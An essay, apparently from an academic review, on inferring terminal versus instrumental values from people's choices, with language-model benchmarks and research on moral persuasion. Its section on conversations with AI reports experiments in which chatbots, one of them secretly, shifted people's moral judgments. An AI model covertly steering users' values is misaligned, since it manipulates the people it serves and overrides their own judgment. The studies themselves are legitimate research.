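All these methods can represent that someone protects a value, but none indicates whether the value is terminal. A model could use the same penalty, lexical priority or ban to represent a man who thinks selling a kidney is wrong in itself and a woman who wants an absolute rule against it only because nobody can reliably screen out desperate sellers. A reliable screening method would change her mind but not his, and none of these models would predict the difference.

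A developer could try to record her reason by replacing the absolute rule against paying donors with one against exploiting them. But as long as every sale carries some risk of exploitation, a rule against any such risk forbids the same schemes as a rule against sales, so her refusals fit both rules.

Developers may also want a system to follow an absolute rule even if nobody holds the matching value. Barrington argues that an AI system that concludes it should kill millions of innocent people is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found something we would want it to do. This argument, like the one for never committing terrorism, justifies an absolute rule on purely instrumental grounds.

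## Whether language models infer the reasons behind choices

A penalty or a ban can record that someone refuses a trade, but not why. Language models might be able to infer the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out for a learner that starts with good assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. Language models may already have such assumptions, because their training text is full of people explaining their objections.

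### Values and surface features

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models attribute a user's choices to a moral value or to a surface feature that coincides with it. In their example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that inferred the patient's reason would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that mistook the specialty for the reason would recommend only family doctors, including brusque ones.

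Each test prompt describes 5, 20 or 40 past choices between two AI tools. The user's preferred value always comes with the same surface feature, and the final choice swaps the features:

| | First tool | Second tool | The user picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | Avoids harm, writes formally | Corrects past errors, writes informally | The first, every time |
| Final choice | Avoids harm, writes informally | Corrects past errors, writes formally | The model has to predict |

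The benchmark uses 11 values, such as justice and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that crowdworkers rated as shallow. A model's score is how often it predicts that the user will stick with the value.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the deeper value in 30% of about 105,000 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at about 40%, and GPT-4.1 mini did worst at 23%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the average fell to 25%, and the written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 33%.

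The past choices are equally likely to come from a user who cares about avoiding harm and from one who likes formal writing, so they can't change the odds between the two. A model that initially assigns a 70% probability to such a user caring mainly about style should still assign 70% after 40 examples. A score below 50% is therefore not an error of logic. The scores fit this account, since they barely changed, from 31% with the fewest examples to 30% with 20 or 40.

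It also isn't obvious that a model should favour the value. People choosing software may care more about how it writes than about whether it puts avoiding harm ahead of correcting errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. Their three studies with people checked the test materials but did not give people the models' task, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%.

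The result with explicit instructions is more worrying because the instructions settle which cue to follow, though the models still had to work out what the value was. When the researchers told the models which value was involved, the models matched it to the right option with high accuracy, as people did. The difficulty therefore seems to be inferring a value from choices. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moral appeals in text, reports a similar weakness in a different task. Models relied strongly on surface cues, while people caught more of the implicit cases.

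The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and whether current ones do better is an open question. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could tell Ann from Ben, because a taste for formal writing is not a mistaken belief. Someone may like formal writing for its own sake and keep liking it whatever they learn, whereas Ann's objection to payment disappears once she learns that exploitation is rare.

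A test of that ability would have to vary what the user believes. For example, a prompt could describe someone who rejects payment for kidneys after reading that it usually exploits donors, and ask how they would vote after learning that the report was wrong. The test would also need people like Ben, who would not change their minds, because otherwise a model could score well by assuming that everyone does.

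A benchmark should also let the model answer that it can't tell, which the Deep Value Benchmark does not. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions about people's preferences that the data may or may not settle. It counts a definite answer to an unsettled question as a failure, which it calls the hallucination of certainty. By this standard, the best response to someone who has only voted no is to ask why.

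### Keeping a user's belief apart from the truth

To predict how new evidence would change Ann's vote, a model has to track her beliefs, including false ones. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it was false than when it was true, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), the drop was only 1.6%.

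In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked into the cause using 10 models that anyone can download. Their prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", so the right answer is always yes. They varied the verb and added instructions about checking whether X was true. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when X was false.

| The user says | No instruction | Must check the facts | Must not check the facts |
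|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| I vaguely remember | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| I am 80% confident | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| I seriously doubt | 69% | 61% | 81% |

A single instruction not to check the facts removed most of the errors, so these models could usually report a person's false belief. By default, they often answered whether the belief was true. That is understandable, since people rarely ask what they themselves believe, and someone who does may want to know if they are right.

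The same habit would do harm in preference learning. A model that replaced Ann's estimate of the risk with the true figure would mistake her for Ben, as a learner that assumes rational expectations does. One cheap precaution would be to describe Ann to the model in the third person, since the newer models in Zou and colleagues' study handled other people's beliefs much better. (The statements in these tests were clearly true or false, and a forecast about exploitation may be harder to handle.)

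Ann may also never state her belief, so the model has to infer it. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories in which one person puts an object away and leaves the room, and another person then moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look for it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that studies commonly find language models somewhat sensitive to what a character believes, but less so than people, and that small changes to a story can make them answer wrongly. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites research on 41 models which found that larger models do better.

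These stories are easier than Ann's case because the character, like the tennis players, has an obvious goal. Ann's no vote alone doesn't reveal her goal or her belief.

### Sorting disagreements into facts and values

People often explain their views unprompted, and language models can sort the explanations. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used three models together to break down opinions about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. The models then compared speakers who disagreed to find which differences caused the others.

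Value judgments made up 11% of these root disagreements in the debate over whether AI could wipe out humanity, and 7% in the debate over jobs. Most of the rest concerned forecasts and causes. In the debate over AI companions, values made up about a third of all disagreements. For example, one guest said that talking to an AI reduces loneliness. Another, Andrew Huberman, does not dispute the measured reductions, but he doubts that a relationship with an artificial partner counts as the good that people want. His objection is like Ben's in that better data on loneliness would not answer it.

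Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted. This is good evidence that models can summarise what people say, but weaker evidence that they can identify the values people leave out. The speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, and the models filled these in by assuming that each speaker was trying to make a coherent argument. But an argument against kidney payments can be made coherent in more than one way, by adding either an objection to selling organs or a fear of exploitation.

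The models also treated a disagreement as fundamental if they judged that settling it would resolve the others. This is in effect an information test in which a model guesses the result. A project that brought opposing experts together for months gives the overall pattern some independent support, since it also traced their disagreements about AI risk mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. But even if a model is right about a debate as a whole, it can be wrong about the person whose values a system is trying to learn.

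### What models themselves refuse to trade

Developers sometimes use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether models reject the same trade-offs as people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models' and people's choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Models often did not trade off a patient's serious crimes against considerations such as dependent children or drinking habits, even where people did. A reward model trained on the models' answers could learn absolute priorities that most people don't have.

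Models can also overlook things that people do treat as off limits. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models about each taboo directly, then hid it in an ordinary request, such as one for help wrapping the hat. In English, GPT-4o mini got 76% of the direct questions right but gave an offensive answer to 71% of the disguised ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 71% and 87%. A model that recognizes a taboo when asked about it directly may therefore still fail to notice when a user's choice depends on one.

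A model's priorities also depend on its instructions. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models choose what to say about someone's cake or poem when the honest opinion might hurt. Instructions to be informative or kind changed how models balanced honesty and kindness more than they change how people do. A model's own trade-offs are therefore an unreliable guide to anyone else's. Because all three studies measure how models behave, they don't show whether a model can recognise that a particular user's refusal is absolute.

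### Interviews and the moral graph

Developers could also use a model to list possible reasons and then ask people which ones apply. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes prompts that ask a model for several reasons why someone might choose one item over another, such as a taste for satirical humour. For votes on kidney payments, the list would need to include beliefs about consequences as well as tastes and values. The list might include both fear of exploitation and repugnance at the sale as possible reasons for Ann's vote, but Ann would have to say which applies.

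In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a chatbot they built to interview people about their values. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might consider whether it is open, which is an instrumental criterion, and whether it allows the intimacy they want from the friendship, which reflects a value.

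The process has two stages:

- Participants pick one of three difficult questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and say what it should take into account. The interviewer asks what they pay attention to in similar choices, and may ask for a personal story or a role model. It checks that the criteria are not merely instrumental and writes them up as a "values card", which the participant can edit.
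- Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and say whether that person has become wiser. If most agree, the program draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows together form a moral graph.

In a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics, 97% ended up with a values card, and the process typically took 15 minutes. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants were as willing to apply values from a different question as values from their own (38% in both cases), so the cards were not tied to a single topic.

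These results are encouraging for a method of reaching agreement, but they don't show how often the interviewer correctly separated instrumental criteria from the rest. To find out, Klingefjord and colleagues would have to follow the interviews with information tests and see whether people's choices changed as their cards implied.

The method could work well for Ann. Her card might describe protecting people who are desperate for money, and a system with accurate facts could infer that she would accept a scheme that rarely exploits anyone. The method may work less well for Ben. When someone states a rule, the interviewer can ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable, which presumes that the rule serves some further purpose. Ben might answer "dignity". A system using his card would then look for ways to respect people's dignity, and it might conclude that a courteous clinic is enough.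 If protected values are rules about acts, as Baron and Spranca think, asking this question could lead the method to treat terminal values as instrumental ones.

Participants who began with something that sounded ideological, such as a slogan about abortion, felt as well represented as everyone else, which counts against this worry. But they were discussing how a chatbot should advise the girl. Someone who thinks abortion is murder could agree with other participants that the chatbot should help her find people with more life experience, and still disagree with them about abortion.

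### Thick models of value

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue for a broader class of methods like this one. They point out that a ranking of preferences cannot easily show that someone values honesty because it enables trust, or health because it lets them be there for their children. Written principles such as "be helpful" can express anything, including slogans, but have no structure that shows how one principle supports or limits another. They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other and what justifies them.

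A model of this kind could in principle give Ann and Ben different entries. It would also need to record how confident people are in the connections between their values. "Honesty enables trust" is a causal claim that could be false in some situations, and the model would need to record whether the person would still care about honesty in those situations. De Font-Reaulx's formula already keeps these parts separate.

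Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. Their main case study is the moral graph, so the evidence for thick models so far comes largely from its trial with 500 Americans.

### Can people report their own reasons?

An interviewer may influence the answers it collects. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people's judgments about which value is wiser. Edelman and colleagues warn that in a long conversation, it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from suggestions by the model that they simply accepted.

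Even a model instructed to stay neutral can change the priorities people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a model whose instructions named no values and forbade it to promote any or recommend an action. The conversation temporarily shifted their reported priorities towards personal interests and away from values about relations with other people. The comparison group read fixed, AI-written considerations and could not reply, so the back-and-forth itself seems to matter. An interview about kidney sales might lead people to put more weight on a seller's freedom to choose than they usually do.

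People may also give reasons that played no part in their choice. The experiments on incest and cannibalism suggest that some people who condemn a taboo act cite harms because they have already condemned it.

A stated reason can still be useful evidence. Suppose again that 70% of people who reject the plan are like Ann and 30% are like Ben. When asked why, 90% of those like Ann mention exploitation, and so do 40% of those like Ben, because it sounds more respectable. Hearing a stranger mention exploitation raises the chance that they are like Ann from 70% to 84%. This is well short of the 98% that the learner reached by showing the stranger a convincing study and seeing them change their vote. If both groups mentioned exploitation equally often, the answer would leave the chance at 70%.

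Interviews and information tests work better together, because an interview can suggest which belief to test and the test can then check the stated reason. Someone who switches to yes when given the information probably meant what they said, but someone who still votes no and raises a new worry may be rationalising, or may have had both worries from the start.

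## Whether protected values change

An interview or an information test takes a few minutes, but a system may act on the result for years, so it matters how long an answer like "I would never accept payment for kidneys" will last. People do sometimes change views they describe as absolute, but it is hard to say how often, because most research on moral persuasion has measured something slightly different.

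*The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) describes two bodies of research that use different questions. Psychologists who study protected values typically ask whether an act should be forbidden no matter how great its benefits. Those who study moral conviction ask how closely an opinion is connected to someone's core moral beliefs. Ben could answer "very closely" about his opposition to kidney sales and still accept them if they led to enough transplants. Direct measures of sacred values exist, such as the questionnaire scale that Hanselmann and Tanner used in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, but the main persuasion experiments below measured opinions or moral conviction.

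Moral opinions are fairly stable when nobody is trying to change them. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, surveyed 1,395 people twice, two days to two months apart, about topics such as alcohol, fast food and same-sex marriage. A one-point difference between two people's first answers predicted a 0.85-point difference between their second answers among people who saw a strong moral basis for their view, compared with 0.73 points among people who saw a weaker one.

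Moral views were slightly more stable than other views, though for a few of the 19 topics, such as coffee, they were less stable. Luttrell and Togans suggest that people with moral views may also avoid those who disagree with them. If so, some of the stability comes from the people around them and might not last if they changed jobs or moved to another town.

### Giving the trade-off another name

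*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once somebody presents it as a routine or a tragic choice, even if its terms haven't changed. Tetlock thinks societies need this flexibility because money is limited. For example, a health service that can't pay for every treatment implicitly puts a price on life.

A minister who announces that a kidney is worth $50,000 is making a taboo trade-off. She could make the same payment sound like a routine trade-off by calling it compensation for lost wages and pain, or like a tragic one by describing a choice between protecting poor donors and saving patients who will otherwise die.

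Someone who accepts the payment under its new name may still hold the same values. If her rule is "never put a price on the body", and she now sees the $50,000 as compensation for time off work, she still has the rule but no longer thinks it applies to this payment. A learner that recorded only her two answers would infer that her objection had weakened, and might then predict that she would accept an auction of kidneys, which would still break her rule.

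*From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) examines the marketing of churches and medicines. In one experiment, 32 students rated how acceptable plans would be for a church or a credit union. A consultant's rebranding plan scored 3.5 for the church and 5.5 for the credit union, while free childcare scored about 5.7 for both. In later experiments, justifications that appealed to community reduced people's distress at commercial methods. When people were alert to the organisation's wish to persuade them, these justifications worked less well and justifications in plain market terms worked better.

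This suggests that the new description works partly through a belief about motives, which could be false. But feeling less upset about a church's advertising is a much smaller change than giving up a protected value, and it isn't clear that the students held one. A separate group of 20 people had confirmed that they expected a church to put community first, which is a much weaker attitude. The hospital experiment on outrage has a similar gap, since Kovacheff and colleagues note that Tetlock's team assumed participants held children's welfare sacred without measuring whether they did.

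The peace-deal experiments by Ginges and colleagues are better evidence, because symbolic concessions softened the reactions of people the researchers had identified as holding a sacred value. An apology may have made the deal an exchange in which both sides gave up something sacred, rather than a surrender. But a settler who is less angry about a deal might still refuse to leave.

Tragic choices can also weaken a taboo in practice. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses the American general George Marshall as a case study of taboos against certain weapons in war. He argues that such a taboo may stop constraining a decision-maker when international and national norms conflict. The decision-maker could still believe in the taboo but think that something else he held sacred was at stake.

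### Moral and practical arguments

Someone who wants to change a moral view can argue that it is morally mistaken or that it has practical drawbacks. Luttrell, Phillip-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, found that moral arguments persuaded people better if their existing view had a moral basis, and practical arguments persuaded them better if it didn't. So argument can change even a strong moral conviction, though it may have to be a moral argument.

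The kind of argument also affects how people hold the view afterwards. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 4,756 Americans in total. Participants read a message about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. The moral version argued against the technology by describing harm, discrimination or lost freedom, the practical version argued against it by describing cost and inefficiency, and the control version only explained it.

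Moral and practical arguments increased opposition by about the same amount, between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of people's answers from the average.) But moral arguments strengthened moral conviction by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while practical arguments weakened it by 0.10 to 0.20. The smallest of these decreases was not statistically significant.

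In the third experiment, participants also played a game for money in which they had to agree on a policy with an opponent. Those who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group. They also gave more support to a mayoral candidate who refused to compromise. The practical argument did not significantly change how much people conceded in the game.

Persuasion can therefore make a value more protected as well as less. A learner that recorded only opposition to hiring algorithms would miss this, because the two groups of readers opposed them about equally. The two arguments also seem to work differently. People who read the moral argument felt more anger and disgust, while those who read the practical one thought more about the financial cost. People who thought more about cost had weaker moral convictions.

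These were new technologies, though, and the researchers measured the effects right after the reading. The results are weak evidence that a leaflet about costs could make someone's view of abortion less rigid.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is a method of political persuasion in which a canvasser asks open questions, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories with a voter. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, traced its history in 2024. Activists in Los Angeles developed it after 52% of California voters approved a ban on gay marriage in 2008. The first published study reported huge effects but was fraudulent. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two of the researchers who exposed the fraud, then tested deep canvassing themselves and found that it worked.

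Kalla and Broockman (2019) followed this up with three larger experiments in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. They surveyed voters, randomly assigned them to different conversations, and surveyed them again in what looked like an unrelated study. The effects below are in standard deviations, averaged over the follow-up surveys and over everyone who came to the door or phone, including people who soon ended the conversation.

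| Topic | Conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people (the earlier Miami study) | Stories and arguments, in person | 0.16 |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Stories and arguments, in person | 0.08 |
| Unauthorised immigrants | Arguments only, in person | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Transgender people | Stories, a video and arguments, in person | 0.08 |
| Transgender people | Stories and arguments, by phone | 0.04 |

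In the immigration experiment, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The conversations took about 11 minutes, and their effect on policy views was still there three to six months later, which is unusually long for such a short conversation.

The arguments-only conversation resembles an information test. Canvassers corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported immigrants, and voters' views did not detectably change. Opposition to immigration may still depend on factual beliefs. The full conversation contained the same corrections, and perhaps voters believed them only when they came from someone who had listened.

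The stories may also have worked by changing how people saw the choice. Canvassers asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion, hoping to remind them of a value they already held. If that is why the stories worked, the voters' terminal values stayed the same and they began to apply one of them to more people.

The experiments don't show whether anyone with a protected value changed their views. The surveys measured prejudice and support for policies, and the average can change even if some people don't. For example, an average effect of 0.08 could mean that everyone moved by 0.08, or that 80% of people moved by 0.10 and the other 20% did not move.

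Abortion is a harder test, since many people on both sides regard it as a matter of principle. According to The Assembly, it was the only topic on which Broockman and Kalla had found no effect from deep canvassing. Kalla, Levine and Broockman tried a different approach in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*. Canvassers for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, listened for what each of 1,034 voters valued and matched their arguments to those values. For instance, a voter who mentioned fairness might hear that women who end a pregnancy deserve fair treatment.

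In two experiments, conversations about abortion made people much more interested in taking action, such as writing to Congress, but there was only some evidence that they changed policy views. These results suggest that success on one moral topic is a poor guide to success on another, though two experiments are not enough to show that abortion views resist persuasion.

### Conversations with AI systems

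A chatbot can argue with millions of people at once and answer each person's reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model responded to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

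That is encouraging for information tests, because it shows that tailored evidence can correct even stubborn factual beliefs. A similar conversation might well persuade Ann that payment rarely exploits donors. But a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and people can believe one without thinking that anything is wrong in itself.

Political opinions mix facts and values, and changes in them seem to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for about nine minutes on average with a model that tried to persuade them of a position. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that conversations with six models also changed the views of 4,088 Americans, and that the size of the change did not differ significantly between models. But participants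 found some models much more compelling than others, so people may be poor judges of how much a conversation has influenced them.

Two experiments from 2026 targeted moral judgments directly. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral argument. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

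| Direction of persuasion | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Ratings of the comparison acts, which people discussed with a neutral chatbot, hardly changed. However, the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own, because some are extreme by chance. The comparison acts had average ratings close to 5.5, near the middle, so they would have drifted less. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the test would have been cleaner if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people away from the middle.

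Someone whose rating falls from 7.5 to 6.8 still thinks the act is seriously wrong, and nothing in these results suggests that anyone went from thinking it is never acceptable to thinking it sometimes is. The chatbot also had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender.

The second experiment comes closer to testing protected values, because it measured people's attachment to moral rules separately from their concern for consequences. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave 124 people 20 moral dilemmas and scored them on both tendencies. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from rules that people must never break, and the other argued for whatever did the most good overall. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas again alone.

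Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for consequences. After two weeks, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

The chatbot that argued from consequences made people care more about outcomes, but it did not significantly weaken their attachment to rules on this measure, either at once or two weeks later. If protected values are rules about acts, as Baron and Spranca think, an argument about benefits could make people more willing to break a rule without weakening their attachment to it. They would be weighing two values differently, like someone who reads about the organ shortage and decides that the lives matter more.

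The participants had discussed the same dilemmas the researchers tested them on, so some may have remembered their conclusions rather than acquired a new outlook. A second experiment partly addresses this concern, because the changes carried over to people's views of social and political policies. But neither score shows whether someone would refuse a trade no matter what they were offered.

The results also don't show whether people's values or their factual beliefs changed. Suppose a chatbot talks both Ann and Ben into approving the kidney plan. It only has to bring Ann's estimate of the risk of exploitation below 50%. Ben already thinks the risk is low, so it has to weaken his objection to payment itself, from −7 to something milder than −4. Their votes would change in the same way. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking people for their factual estimates before and after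 the conversation, and checking whether those estimates changed enough to explain the change in the vote.

### An ethics class on eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion class. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

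Their behaviour changed as well. Campus restaurant receipts were available for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the other group it stayed at 52%. This is some of the best evidence that moral argument can affect what people do, because the students were spending their own money or meal credit and had no obvious reason to impress anyone.

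The class may have worked by teaching students how factory farms treat animals, persuading them that suffering matters whoever feels it, or showing them that their classmates disapproved. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference. In a separate randomised study, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante gave students a talk about the effects of meat on health and the climate, and found that they were still buying less meat three years later. So information about consequences can have a lasting effect on meat purchases, even with little argument about whether eating animals is wrong in itself.

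Few students had a protected value to give up, since most people who eat meat do so out of taste and habit. The class may have given some of them a new moral commitment, but agreeing that factory farming is unethical is not the same as refusing ever to support it. A fairer comparison would be a class that tried to persuade committed vegetarians to eat meat. (It would also be harder to get past an ethics committee.)

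### How a value becomes sacred

Values can also become protected. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed Iranians about deals in which their country would give up nuclear energy. For a small but politically significant minority, the programme had become a sacred value. Offers of economic benefits made these people angrier and more opposed to a deal, as offers of money had done for the settlers and refugees studied by Ginges and colleagues. The researchers did not find this pattern for nuclear weapons.

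Nuclear energy is a modern technology, so people must have come to see Iran's nuclear programme as sacred within a few decades. Group loyalty is a likely reason, because Iranian leaders had long presented the programme as a matter of national independence. But a survey taken at one time can't show how the change happened. Some people may have first believed that Iran needed the energy or had to resist foreign pressure, which is an instrumental belief, and later come to value the programme for its own sake. Others may still hold the instrumental belief but have stopped considering exceptions.

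An experiment on social exclusion provides more direct evidence about group loyalty. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and behavioral correlates of sacred values and vulnerability to violent extremism*, studied young men of Moroccan origin in Spain who were open to violent extremism. The men played a computerised ball game in which the other players stopped passing to some of them. They then rated their willingness to fight and die for values they had earlier classed as sacred or not sacred. The excluded men became more willing to fight for their non-sacred values. A brain region linked to following rules also became more active when they considered those values, as it did for sacred ones.

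Nobody gave the men any information about the values, so a corrected belief can't explain the difference. But the sample was small, it's unclear whether the effect outlasted the session, and willingness to fight is not the same as refusal to trade.

By contrast, the Al Qaeda supporters described earlier became less willing to fight, even for sacred values, when they saw that their peers were less willing. Together, the two experiments suggest that how fiercely people say they would defend a value depends a good deal on their relations with other people. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the value itself has changed.

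### Same-sex marriage over three decades

Few of these experiments followed people for more than six months, and large moral changes may take a generation. In 1996, when the polling company Gallup first asked Americans whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, 27% said yes. In 2025, 68% did. If each answer counted as a choice between recognition and non-recognition, the Bradley-Terry model would score recognition at −1.0 in 1996 and +0.75 in 2025, with non-recognition fixed at 0.

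Younger people replacing older ones explains only part of the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage. Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, used a long-running national survey to separate this effect from people changing their minds, and found that people changing their minds accounted for most of the change over that period. Same-sex marriage was also one of the topics on which Luttrell and Togans found that moral views were especially stable from one month to the next, but views that hardly change in a month can still change a lot over 20 years.

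All three routes probably contributed. Some opponents had predicted harm to children or to marriage, and may have changed their minds when they saw no sign of it. Others came to see the question as one about love and equal treatment instead of sexual conduct. Many learned that a friend or relative was gay, which could have changed their beliefs, sympathies and loyalties at the same time. National polls can't separate these explanations because they record people's answers but not what led to them.

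Gallup's results also don't show how many of the early opponents held a protected value. The question offered no option such as "never, whatever the benefits", so the people who changed their minds may have been mostly those with milder objections. To find out, researchers would have had to identify the absolute opponents in 1996, ask them what they expected to happen, and interview them again over the following decades.

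## When a change of mind counts as a correction

Americans who dropped their opposition to same-sex marriage because the harm they had predicted never appeared were correcting a mistake, but those who dropped it because their friends did may not have discovered any mistake.

A value that changes after new information was therefore not necessarily mistaken. If Ben gave up his objection to kidney payments for the sake of patients on the waiting list, he need not have believed anything false. A value that doesn't change may not be terminal either, because the person may not believe the information, or the value may never have rested on a belief. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (Harsanyi, 1992) describes someone who resents a stranger because the stranger's accent resembles a bad teacher's, perhaps without realising why. Evidence of the stranger's good character might not remove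 the resentment, but it would be odd to call the resentment a terminal value.

An instrumental value can also become a terminal one. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who learns mathematics because he needs it for calculations, and then comes to enjoy it for its own sake. He would keep doing mathematics even if a computer took over the calculations. An information test would show an instrumental value at first and a terminal one a year later, and both results would be right.

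To call a change of mind a correction, we need a standard for what the person should have wanted. Most proposals use informed preference, which is what the person would want if they had the relevant facts and had thought them through. These proposals differ in the details.

### Four versions of the standard

In an earlier paper, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. True preferences are the ones a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought that only a person's own wants can settle what is good for them, so saying that someone wants something bad for them must mean that the want conflicts with their deeper preferences. His later paper gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and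 asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A.

By this standard Ann's vote against kidney payments was a mistake and Ben's was not, since he already knew the risk. But an informed preference can still be nasty. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up what is good for society, even if people would still hold them with full information.

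Richard Brandt proposed a more psychological test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at an appropriate time, and the desires that survive count as rational. This test could address the resentment of the stranger, which no single fact would correct. But *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the procedure separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. Suppose Ben watches dozens of films of kidney operations and his repugnance fades, much as medical students get used to blood. It isn't obvious that he has learned anything about whether selling a kidney is wrong. Brandt's defenders could reply that a desire counts as rational only if it survives because the person sees that it is reasonable, but they would then need to explain separately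 what makes it reasonable.

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) replaced the treated patient with an adviser. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his situation, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want. The answer is clear fluids. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, because that may differ from what he would want for Lonnie. Lonnie, for instance, badly needs information that Lonnie-Plus already has.

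In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to a future AI far more capable than people. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him much. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, had developed further together and were more like the people they wish they were.

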